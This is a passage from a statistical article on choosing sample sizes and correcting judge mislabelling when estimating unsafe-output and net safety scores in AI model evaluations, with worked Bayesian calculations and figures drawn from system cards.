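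The formula can be inaccurate in small samples because, as De Santis (2021) notes in *Sample size requirements*, intervals from a normal approximation may not contain their stated posterior probability. If the prior is strongly skewed, the formula can be inaccurate even when the sample size seems large enough. In one example from M'Lan and colleagues, which uses a beta(2, 448) prior with a mean of about 0.4%, the exact calculation gives 53 observations and the formula gives 151. An evaluator who expects very few unsafe outputs would have a similarly skewed prior and should use simulation instead of the formula.

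### What an average leaves unprotected

A sample size can meet the limit on average and still give intervals that exceed it more than half the time. Under the (1, 1, 1) prior, the probability that V exceeds a value v is (4/3)·(1 − v)^(3/2), for any v of at least 1/4. With 723 answers, 51% of the data sets expected under this prior therefore produce an interval longer than 0.10. One in ten produces an interval longer than 0.132, and the longest possible interval is about 0.145.

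The program *bhpd1*, which accompanies Joseph, Wolfson and du Berger's 1995 paper, reports the longest interval that can occur alongside the sample size. Their worked example has a beta(2, 1.5) prior, a 96% interval and a limit of 0.09 on the average length, for which the average-length criterion gives 378 observations. The longest possible interval is then 0.105, which occurs when 188 of the 378 are successes. The program gives 0.0035 as the prior probability of exactly 188 successes, but many other counts also produce intervals longer than 0.09. By the normal approximation, about 64% of the data sets expected under that prior do.

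For the net score, the long intervals occur in polarised populations, where most cases are in the top or bottom category and the two are about equally common. An AI system that refuses half of all dangerous requests and fully complies with the other half is one example. In AIR-BENCH Live, DeepSeek R1 had a net score of −0.04. If few of its outputs were intermediate, a sample of 723 outputs would give an interval about 0.145 long. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net score of 0.78, so the same sample size would give an interval at most 0.091 long, however its outputs were divided among the categories. A fixed sample size therefore gives a more precise estimate for the safer model, but an evaluator comparing the two would probably prefer more precision for the less safe one.

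Statisticians have proposed several stricter or simply different targets:

- The average-coverage criterion fixes the length of the interval and requires its average posterior probability to be at least 95%.
- The median-length criterion limits the median length instead of the mean.
- The worst-outcome criterion limits the length for every possible data set.

The table gives the sample size for each under a uniform prior, with a 95% interval and a length of 0.10. M'Lan and colleagues computed the figures for a single proportion exactly. The figures for the net score are new and use the large-sample approximation.

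| Criterion | Single proportion | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 234 | 723 |
| Median length | 285 | 735 |
| Average coverage | 274 | about 810 |
| Worst outcome | 381 | 1,537 |

The worst outcome for the net score is V = 1, an even split between the extremes with nothing in the middle. The figure of 1,537 is also the usual frequentist sample size when nothing is known about the proportions. (Crediting the prior with its three answers would bring it down to 1,534.)

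Average coverage and the ALC both concern averages, so neither guarantees that a particular data set will meet the target, as *Bayesian approach for sample size determination, illustrated with Soil Health Card data* points out.

M'Lan and colleagues define the median criterion using the median interval length over all possible counts from 0 to n, with each count weighted equally. The counts are equally probable under a uniform prior, so the equal weighting matters only under other priors. In their example, researchers want to estimate how common osteoporosis is among women aged 80 and over, with a prior centred on 42% and a limit of 0.05 on the interval's length. The ALC gives a sample size of 1,418 women, and the median criterion gives 1,133. They write that half the data sets will meet the limit with 1,133 women, but only about 1% would if the data sets were weighted by their prior predictive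 probability. This is because only results far from 42% give a short enough interval, and such results are improbable under that prior. The equal weighting also explains why their median-length sample sizes barely change from one prior to another.

Guaranteeing the length in every case increases the sample size much more in some studies than in others. For osteoporosis, the worst-outcome size is 1,487, only 69 more than the ALC size, because the prior is already close to the worst case of 50%. M'Lan and colleagues would be inclined to use the larger sample there. In an example from Joseph and Bélisle, the increase is far larger. A surgical technique probably succeeds between 75% and 95% of the time, and the investigators want an interval no longer than 0.04. They need 1,070 patients to achieve this on average, 1,639 to achieve it in 90% of the expected data sets, and 2,358 to achieve it in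 all of them.

The 90% version is a sensible compromise for the net score as well. Under the (1, 1, 1) prior, it takes about 1,260 answers for a length of 0.10, compared with 723 to achieve that length on average and 1,537 to guarantee it. If a language model does the grading, an extra 800 outputs may take very little effort, and it is simplest to plan for the worst case. If people do the grading, the difference could be weeks of work. All of these figures assume correct labels, and an error-prone judge requires a different calculation. They also assume a sample size fixed in advance, but an evaluator who can add outputs in batches could instead continue until the interval is short enough.

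For a benchmark that reports a mean grade, a length limit of 0.10 on the benchmark's own scale corresponds to a limit of 0.20 for Δ. The ALC then requires 178 outputs, rather than the 723 required for a limit of 0.10 for Δ.

### Choosing by the cost of mistakes

None of these criteria gives a reason to set the limit at 0.10 rather than 0.05. Some statisticians think this shows that the whole approach starts from the wrong question. On their view, people collect data in order to decide something, so the right sample size balances the cost of collecting more data against the losses from deciding badly. *Sample size*, a chapter of a textbook on decision theory, states the underlying principle that the value of an experiment depends on how people plan to use its results. In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, Dennis Lindley (1998) argues for this view in trials that test whether two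 drugs are equivalent. He holds that declaring equivalence is a decision and not purely an inference, and finds that analysing it as a decision leads to seriously different results from the usual significance tests.

A simple loss shows what the approach involves. Suppose an error of size e in the estimated net score costs k·e², and each answer costs c. Under the (1, 1, 1) prior, the expected squared error after n answers is 1/[2(n + 3)], so the expected total cost is

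k/[2(n + 3)] + c·n.

This is smallest when n + 3 = √(k/2c). The same formula gives the loss that would justify a given sample size. For 723 answers to be the best choice, the loss from an error of 0.05 would have to equal the cost of collecting about 2,600 answers. Anyone who adopts a limit of 0.10 implicitly accepts a similar trade-off between error and sampling cost, usually without calculating it.

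Real decisions rarely have a loss this smooth. If a company will release a model only when its net score is above 0.5, a precise estimate is useful for a model near 0.5 but makes almost no difference for one near 0.9. A limit on interval length is the same for both models, which makes it too simple a target for a release decision. A decision analysis could avoid a lot of grading on models that are already clearly above or below the threshold.

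The usual reply is that realistic loss functions are hard to derive and specific to each application, which is why Joseph and Bélisle set decision-theoretic criteria aside. According to the abstract of *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), scientists typically have no clear idea of the utility of their results and should not normally be expected to. Even researchers who favor the decision-theoretic approach tend not to specify a utility function. *Sample size and classification error for Bayesian change-point models with unlabelled sub-groups* calls the full approach the preferred method but leaves out utility functions because they depend so heavily on the application.

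This difficulty arises in safety evaluations because an evaluator would have to put a number on how bad it would be to release a model that gives usable instructions for serious harm, and another on how bad it would be to hold back a model that does not. Readers of the same evaluation would choose very different numbers. An interval of known length is useful to all of them, which is a good reason to report one. It is a weaker reason to choose the sample size from the interval's length alone, at least when the evaluator knows which decision the result will inform.

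The R package *bayespmtools*, written for studies that validate medical risk models, lets a planner set a target for the expected interval width, for the width with a stated level of assurance, or for the value of the information. A value-of-information target for a net score would need a loss function that evaluators could agree on.

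## Is a net score the right quantity when unsafe outputs are rare?

The net score assumes that one safe output makes up for one unsafe output, which few people would accept when the unsafe outputs are seriously dangerous. Also, when unsafe outputs are rare, a sample large enough to estimate the net score may contain almost none of them.

### The case for subtracting

The main advantage of a net score is that it counts refusals as well as unsafe outputs. Suppose two models each give an unsafe output for 5% of dangerous requests. One refuses the other 95%, while the other refuses 35% and gives partial or evasive answers to 60%. Their unsafe rates are equal, but their net scores are 0.90 and 0.30. The score is also easy to work with because it is an average and its variance has a short formula. The score for a whole benchmark is therefore the weighted average of the scores for its risk categories.

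Some benchmarks of factual accuracy subtract for a related reason. If only right answers count, a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested models on 6,000 difficult questions covering 42 topics and told them that abstaining was better than being wrong. A grading model sorted the answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The benchmark's headline number, the Omniscience Index, is

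100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Partially correct answers and abstentions both count as 0, so the index is a net score multiplied by 100.

Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones changes how models rank. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest. These rates give an index of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku, so Haiku ranks higher despite having fewer than half as many correct answers.

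The penalty for a wrong answer determines how likely an answer must be to be right before a model should give it. If a wrong answer scores −p, a right one scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right exceeds p/(1 + p). The index uses p = 1, so a model raises its expected score by giving any answer that is more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 9 would raise the threshold to 90%, which seems closer to what a doctor checking a dose would want. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that a model that abstained from every question would score 0 and rank fourth of the 36 models they tested. They report accuracy and the rate of wrong answers alongside the index.

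Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a similar score in *CRAG* for systems that search for information before answering. Their human graders gave 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The automatic graders gave 1 to both perfect and acceptable answers, which turns the average into an ordinary net score. The two averages can differ even if every grader is right. With 60 perfect, 10 acceptable, 10 missing and 20 incorrect answers, the human scale gives 0.45 and the automatic scale gives 0.50.

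In both benchmarks, declining to answer gets the middle grade, but on a set of dangerous requests, refusing gets the top grade. A model that refuses everything then has a net score of 1, so the net score cannot detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. An evaluator has to measure over-refusal on a second set of prompts.

### Two models with the same net score

Suppose Model A's outputs are 1% unsafe, 9% intermediate and 90% safe, and Model B's are 5% unsafe, 1% intermediate and 94% safe. Both have a net score of 0.89. Over 100,000 dangerous requests, Model A would produce 1,000 unsafe outputs and Model B 5,000.

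The scores tie because Model B's four extra percentage points of unsafe outputs are offset by four extra points of safe ones. Moving equal numbers of outputs from the middle category to the safe and unsafe categories leaves Δ unchanged. For any positive net score, the unsafe rate can be anywhere from 0 to (1 − Δ)/2, which for a score of 0.89 means from 0 to 5.5%. Rocks points out that fewer mixes are possible as the score approaches 1, and only one mix gives a score of exactly 1. This is reassuring for a company tracking customers, for which five percentage points is a modest difference, but less so for safety, where five points could separate a model that never produces an unsafe output from one that does so 5% of the time. The net score alone guarantees an unsafe rate of at most 0.1% only if it is at least 0.998.

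Something similar has happened with a real model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. These increases nearly cancelled, leaving its net accuracy score slightly below that of Mythos 5, within the error bars. Anyone who saw only the net score would conclude that little had changed.

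### Which criticisms of the Net Promoter Score carry over

Marketing researchers have criticised the Net Promoter Score for two decades, partly for its arithmetic. Dawes (2023), in *The Net Promoter Score*, objects that the score treats an answer of 6 the same as an answer of 0. In an example with ten answers, changing one 9 to an 8 lowers the mean from 6.9 to 6.8 and the Net Promoter Score from −20 to −30. In a survey of six American financial brands, mean answers ranged only from 8.3 to 8.7, while Net Promoter Scores ranged from 34 to 55.

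To measure the extra volatility, Dawes drew ten samples of 200 answers from a simulated population that never changed. From one sample to the next, the Net Promoter Score changed by an average of 10% and the mean answer by 2%, so Dawes concludes that the score is five times as variable. This overstates the difference, because a percentage change depends on where zero falls on the scale. In the published results, the Net Promoter Score moved by an average of 5.1 points on a 200-point scale, and the mean by 0.14 points on a 10-point scale. Relative to the length of each scale, grouping the answers makes the score a little under twice as variable as the mean. Grouping may help for some purposes, since Rocks cites research in which the grouped score predicted customer retention better than the mean did.

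Information loss is a more serious problem for AI outputs than for surveys. A survey company can go back to the original answers from 0 to 10, but a grader using a three-grade rubric often records only the grade. Instructions for picking a lock and instructions for making a nerve agent may both get the bottom grade. Unless the graders also record severity, someone has to grade the outputs again to tell them apart.

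The objection to arbitrary cut-offs also applies here. Dawes cites research in which people who answered 7 or 8 had positive feelings about the company, although the score counts them as neutral. In another study, 95% of people who said they would not recommend a brand neither recommended it nor criticised it to others. Detractors could still account for most negative word of mouth, since a small minority of them could produce nearly all of it.

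The bottom grade for AI outputs has the same ambiguity. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively to see more kinds of failure. In one test, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Many of the outputs the evaluation flagged actively discouraged drug use. A three-grade rubric could put these in the middle grade, which would lower the unsafe rate without any change in the model. In its new tests on influence operations, such as networks of fake online personas, Anthropic counts partial help as harmful.

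The best-known criticism, that the score does not predict company growth, does not apply here because nobody uses these grades to forecast revenue. Dawes found mixed evidence on whether the score predicts growth. One study of five industries found an average correlation of 0.15 between the score and revenue growth, and another found about 0.60. Some of the early support came from growth that had happened before the surveys. Whether grades on test prompts predict harm in real use is a comparable question, but studies of customers can't answer it.

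Dawes advises that companies using the score also ask for the mean answer, the percentages of promoters and detractors, and a confidence interval. The equivalent advice for a safety evaluation is to publish the unsafe and safe rates along with the net score.

### Changing the weights or reporting both rates

A defender of the Bayesian method can reply that nothing in it requires equal weights. Let a safe output score 1, an intermediate one 0 and an unsafe one −w. The average is then

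S = θ3 − w·θ1.

Model A scores 0.90 − 0.01w and Model B scores 0.94 − 0.05w. The scores are equal only at w = 1, the weight used in the net score, and Model A scores higher under any heavier penalty. At w = 10, Model A scores 0.80 and Model B scores 0.44.

The Dirichlet posterior stays the same, and the general variance formula given earlier covers these weights. The required sample does change. With large samples, the variance of S is approximately

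(w²·θ1 + θ3 − S²) / n.

For Model A with equal weights (w = 1), the numerator is 0.118, and an interval of length 0.10 requires about 180 outputs. When w = 10, the numerator is 1.26, and the same length requires about 1,940. The increase is appropriate because an evaluator who cares ten times as much about unsafe outputs needs to know their frequency more precisely.

The weights can also depend on the results. *KARL* (2026), a method for training models to abstain when they do not know an answer, uses a reliability score whose weights change with the abstention rate. The more questions a model answers, the more heavily its wrong answers count. This score is not a simple average, so the short formulas for the mean and variance do not apply, but the simulation method used earlier for the net score still works.

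But someone has to choose w, which brings back the difficulty of agreeing on a loss function. Reporting the unsafe and safe rates separately avoids the choice and needs no extra data or modelling, because under a Dirichlet posterior each proportion on its own has a beta distribution. For the unsafe rate, the parameters are α1* and α2* + α3*.

Suppose evaluators grade 1,000 outputs from each model and the grades match the true proportions exactly. With a (1, 1, 1) prior, the posterior gives these 95% intervals, calculated with the normal approximation for the net score and with 2.5% in each tail for the unsafe rate:

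| | Net score | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.887 ± 0.022 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Model B | 0.887 ± 0.028 | 3.8% to 6.5% |

The models have identical net scores, so no sample size would reveal a difference on that measure. But their intervals for the unsafe rate are far apart, and even samples of about 280 outputs from each model would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference in unsafe rates.

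Two rates do not always give a ranking. A model that is both less often unsafe and more often safe than another is better under any sensible weights. But Model B is more often safe and also more often unsafe than Model A, so the reader has to decide which difference matters more. It seems better for readers to make that decision knowingly than to accept the weights built into the formula, though reporting a net score alongside the two rates does no harm.

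### A precise net score from two unsafe outputs

In the calculation for Model A, about 180 outputs were enough for a net-score interval of length 0.10. On average, 1.8 of those outputs would be unsafe, and there is a 16% chance that none would be.

The estimate of the net score can be precise anyway because it depends mostly on the other two grades. The variance of a single coded output is the sum of three terms, one for each pair of grades:

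θ1·θ2 + θ2·θ3 + 4·θ1·θ3 = 0.0009 + 0.0810 + 0.0360 = 0.1179.

Over two-thirds of the total comes from the middle term, which reflects how outputs divide between intermediate and safe. A sample size chosen for the net score therefore mainly serves to estimate the split between evasive answers and refusals.

If 2 of the 180 outputs are unsafe, the 95% interval for the unsafe rate under a (1, 1, 1) prior runs from 0.3% to 3.9%. An evaluator would know the net score to within about 0.05 but not whether the model produces an unsafe output once in 300 requests or once in 26. A sample of 723, which the average-length criterion requires under the flat prior, would help, but it would contain only about seven unsafe outputs.

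### When no output is unsafe

For a safer model, the sample may contain no unsafe outputs at all. Under a Dirichlet prior with parameters (α1, α2, α3), the posterior for the unsafe rate after n such outputs is a beta distribution with parameters α1 and n + α2 + α3. If α1 = 1, the probability that the rate exceeds t is

(1 − t)^(n + α2 + α3).

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of roughly 3/(n + α2 + α3), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The frequentist version, 3/n, is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 outputs with none unsafe, the unsafe rate is probably below 0.3%.

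Other priors give different bounds. The table shows the 95% posterior upper bound on the unsafe rate when none of the n outputs is unsafe, and the posterior mean at n = 100. All the figures come from the beta distribution.

| Prior | Bound, n = 10 | Bound, n = 100 | Bound, n = 1,000 | Mean, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 22.1% | 2.9% | 0.30% | 0.97% |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 16.4% | 1.9% | 0.19% | 0.49% |
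| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 5.8% | 0.58% | 0.058% | 0.10% |
| (1, 9, 90) | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.27% | 0.50% |

The bounds under (1, 1, 1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) still differ by a factor of five after 1,000 outputs, and the factor would be about the same after a million, although more data usually makes the choice of prior less important. A run of n outputs with none unsafe is strong evidence against rates much higher than 1/n, but it hardly distinguishes between rates well below 1/n. The bound therefore depends on the shape of the prior near zero, which is determined by α1. This is why the (1, 9, 90) prior gives a bound close to that of the (1, 1, 1) prior, even though it counts as 100 earlier outputs.

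The (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) prior counts as only 0.3 of an output, but it gives a 34% probability, before any testing, that the unsafe rate is below one in a thousand. The (1, 1, 1) prior gives 0.2%. A developer who used the weaker-looking prior to support a safety claim would be relying heavily on an assumption that most readers wouldn't notice.

For an upper bound, α1 = 1 is a reasonable default because it gives nearly the same answer as the rule of three and does not assume that the model is probably very safe.

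### The uniform prior in small samples

The same prior is a poor choice for a point estimate. Before any data are collected, the expected unsafe rate under a (1, 1, 1) prior is one-third. After n outputs with x1 unsafe, the estimated unsafe rate is (x1 + 1)/(n + 3). The table shows the average of this estimate, and of the estimated net score, for samples from Model A, whose true unsafe rate is 1% and true net score is 0.89.

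| Outputs | Average estimate of unsafe rate | Average estimate of net score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5% | 0.685 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.864 |
| 180 | 1.5% | 0.875 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.887 |

With 180 outputs, the prior lowers the net score by 0.015, a small error compared with the interval's half-length of 0.05. But it also raises the estimated unsafe rate by half, and reducing that error to a tenth of the true rate takes nearly 1,000 outputs.

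A smaller α1 reduces the distortion. Under the (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) prior, the average estimate from 100 outputs is 1.1%, but that prior gave the overconfident bounds. One solution is to report the raw proportion, x1/n, as the estimate and use a prior with α1 = 1 for the upper bound. Another is to use a prior based on earlier tests of similar models, provided the evaluator also publishes the bound under (1, 1, 1) so that readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the earlier tests.

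### How many outputs a useful estimate needs

An interval of plus or minus one percentage point is informative when the unsafe rate is 20% and nearly useless when it is 0.1%. For rare outputs it makes more sense to set the precision relative to the rate. If the 95% interval should extend no more than a fraction r of the rate on either side, the normal approximation gives

n ≈ 3.84·(1 − θ1) / (r²·θ1).

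| Unsafe rate | Within 50% of the rate | Within 20% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 290 | 1,800 | 7,300 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 96,000 | 380,000 |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |

When the rate is small, the evaluator needs to find about 15 unsafe outputs for the first column, 96 for the second and 384 for the third, however many safe outputs must be checked along the way. With only 15, the true interval is noticeably lopsided, so the first column is a rough guide. The evaluator also has to guess the rate in advance or keep sampling until enough unsafe outputs appear.

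Showing that a rate is below a limit takes fewer outputs than estimating the rate. Under a (1, 1, 1) prior, if none of 2,993 outputs is unsafe, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% probability. But a test that requires no unsafe outputs can fail a model that is within the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of producing 2,993 outputs with none unsafe, and even at a true rate of 0.01% the chance is 74%. Allowing a few unsafe outputs requires a larger sample but makes the test less likely to fail a model whose rate is below the limit.

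All these sample sizes assume correct labels, and false alarms from a judge can easily outnumber the real cases when those are rare.

### What developers publish

AI developers describe their safety tests in system cards, which they release with new models. Anthropic's card from September 2026 reports two separate rates. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests for which the output did not facilitate the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of sensitive but legitimate requests that the model declined. Each set of prompts covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table shows the over-refusal rate and the unsafe output rate, which is 100% minus the harmless response rate. "API" means direct access without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), and claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer product.

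| Model | Unsafe, API | Unsafe, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% ± 0.73 | 0.47% ± 0.08 | 0% | 0.34% ± 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% ± 0.16 | 1.46% ± 0.14 | 0.09% ± 0.02 | 0.47% ± 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% ± 0.15 | 0.80% ± 0.07 | 0.59% ± 0.05 | 1.54% ± 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% ± 0.21 | 0.46% ± 0.07 | 0.01% ± 0.01 | 0.59% ± 0.08 |

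These results exclude the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. (Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest version: Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November 9.)

The claude.ai instructions cut Fable 5.1's unsafe rate by a factor of eleven but raised its over-refusal rate from 0% to 0.34%. The separate rates show this trade-off, but a net score on harmful requests would not. An evaluator could subtract the over-refusal rate from the harmless response rate, but the result would be a different quantity from the net score in earlier sections because the two rates come from different prompts. The three-category model therefore does not apply, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances.

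If 5.33% of Fable 5.1's API outputs were unsafe and there were no middle grade, its net score would be 0.89, the same as Models A and B. Its unsafe rate would be slightly higher than Model B's and five times Model A's.

The error bars for Fable 5.1's unsafe rate show why relative precision matters. The error bar on claude.ai is one-ninth as wide as the one on the API, but it is a slightly larger share of the rate (17% against 14%).

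The tables don't include the number of prompts, and readers can't infer a common sample size from the error bars. If the bars are 95% intervals for independent outputs, Fable 5.1's API result corresponds to about 3,600 outputs and Opus 5's to about 53,000. Either the numbers of outputs differed greatly or Anthropic calculated the bars another way.

Rates at or near 0% or 100% are the hardest to interpret. Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate of 0% on the API has no error bar. In the child-safety tests, several harmless response rates of 100% also have none, while Fable 5.1's rate is 99.90% ± 0.15, a range that extends past 100%. The Wald interval described earlier would behave the same way. Under a (1, 1, 1) prior, a perfect result on 100 prompts is consistent with an unsafe rate of up to 2.9%, while a perfect result on 10,000 prompts is consistent with a rate of only up to 0.03%. Publishing the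 number of prompts would let readers distinguish these cases.

Anthropic does give a sample size for its influence-operations tests, which use 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. If the conversations were independent and a model behaved well in all 160, the upper bound for its failure rate would still be 1.8%.

OpenAI also treats the two kinds of error separately. It describes GPT-6 Astra as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals, which means that neither measure got worse and at least one got better. This comparison doesn't require weighting one kind of error against the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also tests safe responses separately for challenging prompts, users under 18 and tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

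### Finding rare outputs without millions of samples

Evaluators can reduce the required sample size by sampling more heavily from requests that are more likely to produce unsafe outputs. Suppose 2% of requests belong to a risky group in which 40% of outputs are unsafe, and the rate among all other requests is 0.2%. The overall unsafe rate is about 1%. A random sample of 1,000 outputs estimates this rate with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. If the evaluator takes 183 outputs from the risky group and 817 from the rest, then weights the two rates by the groups' true shares, the standard error falls to 0.17 percentage points. A random sample would need about 3,400 outputs to reach the same standard error.

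Importance sampling extends this idea from groups to individual prompts. The evaluator draws prompts from a distribution that favours dangerous ones, then multiplies each unsafe result by the prompt's ordinary probability divided by its probability under the new distribution. This corrects for the oversampling if the new distribution can still produce every prompt that leads to an unsafe output. If it almost never produces some of those prompts, the estimate will usually be too low and its error bar too narrow.

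Evaluators may be able to calculate the probability of a specific harmful text without waiting for the model to write it. A language model assigns a probability to each next word or word fragment, and multiplying these probabilities along the text gives the probability of the whole, even if it is one in a billion. Evaluators can also estimate how likely each of several thousand prompts is to produce an unsafe output, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to the worst prompt among millions. This extrapolation assumes that the extreme prompts continue the pattern of the tested ones. A new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) could break that pattern.

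## What do wrong labels do to the estimate?

A judge that mislabels one safe output in a hundred as unsafe can double the apparent unsafe rate of a good model, because safe outputs far outnumber unsafe ones. Grading more outputs does not help, since the interval then narrows around the wrong value. Correcting the estimate requires knowing how often the judge errs, and the judge's own labels contain almost no information about that.

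### The confusion matrix

The confusion matrix M describes the judge's errors. The entry Mij is the probability that an output whose true grade is i receives label j, so each row sums to 1. The example in this table, with invented numbers, describes a fairly good judge:

| True grade | Labelled unsafe | Labelled intermediate | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Intermediate | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
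| Safe | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Write q1, q2 and q3 for the expected proportions of outputs with each label. Outputs of all three true grades can receive the unsafe label, so

q1 = θ1·M11 + θ2·M21 + θ3·M31,

and the other two labels work the same way. In matrix notation q = Mᵀθ, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged.

Model A from the previous section had true proportions of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. For the unsafe label,

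q1 = 0.0080 + 0.0045 + 0.0090 = 0.0215,

and the full set of label proportions is (0.0215, 0.114, 0.8645). The apparent unsafe rate is more than twice the true one. Only 37% of the outputs labelled unsafe really are unsafe, and 42% are safe.

Wrong labels lower the net score from 0.89 to 0.843. With labels coded −1, 0 and 1, a safe output scores 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94 on average instead of 1. Safe outputs make up 90% of the total, so errors on them lower the net score by 0.90 × 0.06 = 0.054. Errors on the other two grades raise it by 0.007.

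Model B, with true proportions of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, has an apparent unsafe rate of 4.99%, almost exactly the true 5%, because the judge's misses and false alarms happen to cancel. The two models' true unsafe rates differ by a factor of five, but their apparent rates differ by a factor of only 2.3.

### Correcting the unsafe rate

The algebra is easiest with two grades, unsafe and not unsafe. Let Se be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that an unsafe output is labelled unsafe. Let Sp be its specificity, the probability that any other output is not, so that 1 − Sp is the false-positive rate. The apparent unsafe rate is

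p = Se·θ1 + (1 − Sp)·(1 − θ1),

and solving for the true rate gives

θ1 = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges. The correction requires Se + Sp > 1, which means that the judge flags a larger share of unsafe outputs than of other outputs. For Model A, the sensitivity is 0.80 and the false-positive rate is 0.0135/0.99, or 1.36%. The corrected rate is (0.0215 − 0.0136)/(0.80 − 0.0136), or 1%, which matches the true rate.

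Subtracting the true rate from the apparent one shows the direction of the error:

p − θ1 = (1 − Sp)·(1 − θ1) − (1 − Se)·θ1.

These terms, the false alarms and the misses, cancel when θ1 equals (1 − Sp)/[(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)], which is 6.4% for this judge. The labels overstate the unsafe rate when it is below 6.4% and understate it when it is above. Lee and colleagues show the same pattern for accuracy, using a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its labels overstate a model's accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understate it when the true value is above 75%.

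When unsafe outputs are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. If the evaluator assumes that Model A's false-positive rate is 2% instead of 1.36%, the corrected unsafe rate drops from 1% to 0.19%. Assuming a false-positive rate of 2.5% makes the corrected rate negative. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.90 instead of 0.80 only lowers the corrected rate from 1% to 0.89%.

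Merging the intermediate and safe grades can also bias the estimate. Model A's 1.36% false-positive rate is a weighted average of 5% on intermediate outputs and 1% on safe ones, so it depends on the model's mix of outputs as well as on the judge. For Model B the rate is 1.04%, and correcting Model B's results with Model A's figure gives an unsafe rate of 4.6% instead of 5%.

The full matrix avoids this, because θ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹q whenever M has an inverse. For the net score, the correction is to count this judge's labels as −1.308, −0.049 and 1.068 instead of −1, 0 and 1, which brings the average back to 0.89. The wider spread of values makes the estimate noisier, so it takes more outputs to reach a given precision.

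### A shorter interval around the wrong value

The table shows typical 95% intervals for Model A when an evaluator treats the labels as correct. The intervals use the normal approximation and no prior. The last column is the probability that the interval for the net score contains its true value of 0.89.

| Outputs | Net score | Unsafe rate | Chance of containing 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.782 to 0.904 | 0.0% to 4.3% | 67% |
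| 723 | 0.812 to 0.874 | 1.1% to 3.2% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.835 to 0.851 | 1.9% to 2.4% | below 0.1% |

With 180 outputs, sampling error hides much of the bias, but with 10,000 the interval is very short and almost certain to miss the true value. The average-length criterion doesn't detect this problem because it depends only on the interval's length. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 outputs per evaluation, the uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

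### Adding the judge's errors to the Bayesian model

Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, extend the Dirichlet-multinomial model to data with wrong labels. The true proportions keep their Dirichlet prior, and each row of M gets one of its own. If x1, x2 and x3 now count labels, the probability of the data is proportional to

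q1^x1 · q2^x2 · q3^x3, with q = Mᵀθ.

The posterior is no longer a Dirichlet distribution, so they sample from it by Gibbs sampling. Given current values of θ and M, the computer draws a possible true grade for every output. Given those grades, it draws new values of θ and M from Dirichlet distributions, discarding any that break the model's constraints. Repeating these two steps many times produces draws from the posterior.

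The model has more unknowns than the labels can determine. With m grades, θ has m − 1 free values and M has m(m − 1), for a total of m² − 1, but the label proportions have only m − 1 degrees of freedom. For three grades, there are eight unknowns and two observed quantities. The model is therefore non-identifiable, meaning that different parameter values can give the same probability to every possible data set.

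Some of this ambiguity comes from relabelling. Swapping Model A's unsafe and safe proportions, along with the matching rows of M, gives a model that is unsafe 90% of the time and a judge that labels 95% of unsafe outputs safe. Together they produce labels in the same proportions as the original. For m grades, there are m! such permutations, or six for three grades. Swartz and colleagues show that with two grades and flat priors on all parameters, the posterior mean of the true proportion is exactly one-half, whatever the data.

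Any one of four constraints removes these permutations:

- Along each row, the probability falls as the label moves further from the true grade. This suits ordered grades.
- In each row, the correct label is the most probable.
- For each pair of grades, the two probabilities of a correct label add up to more than the two probabilities of confusing one with the other.
- In each column, the label is most probable for outputs that truly have that grade.

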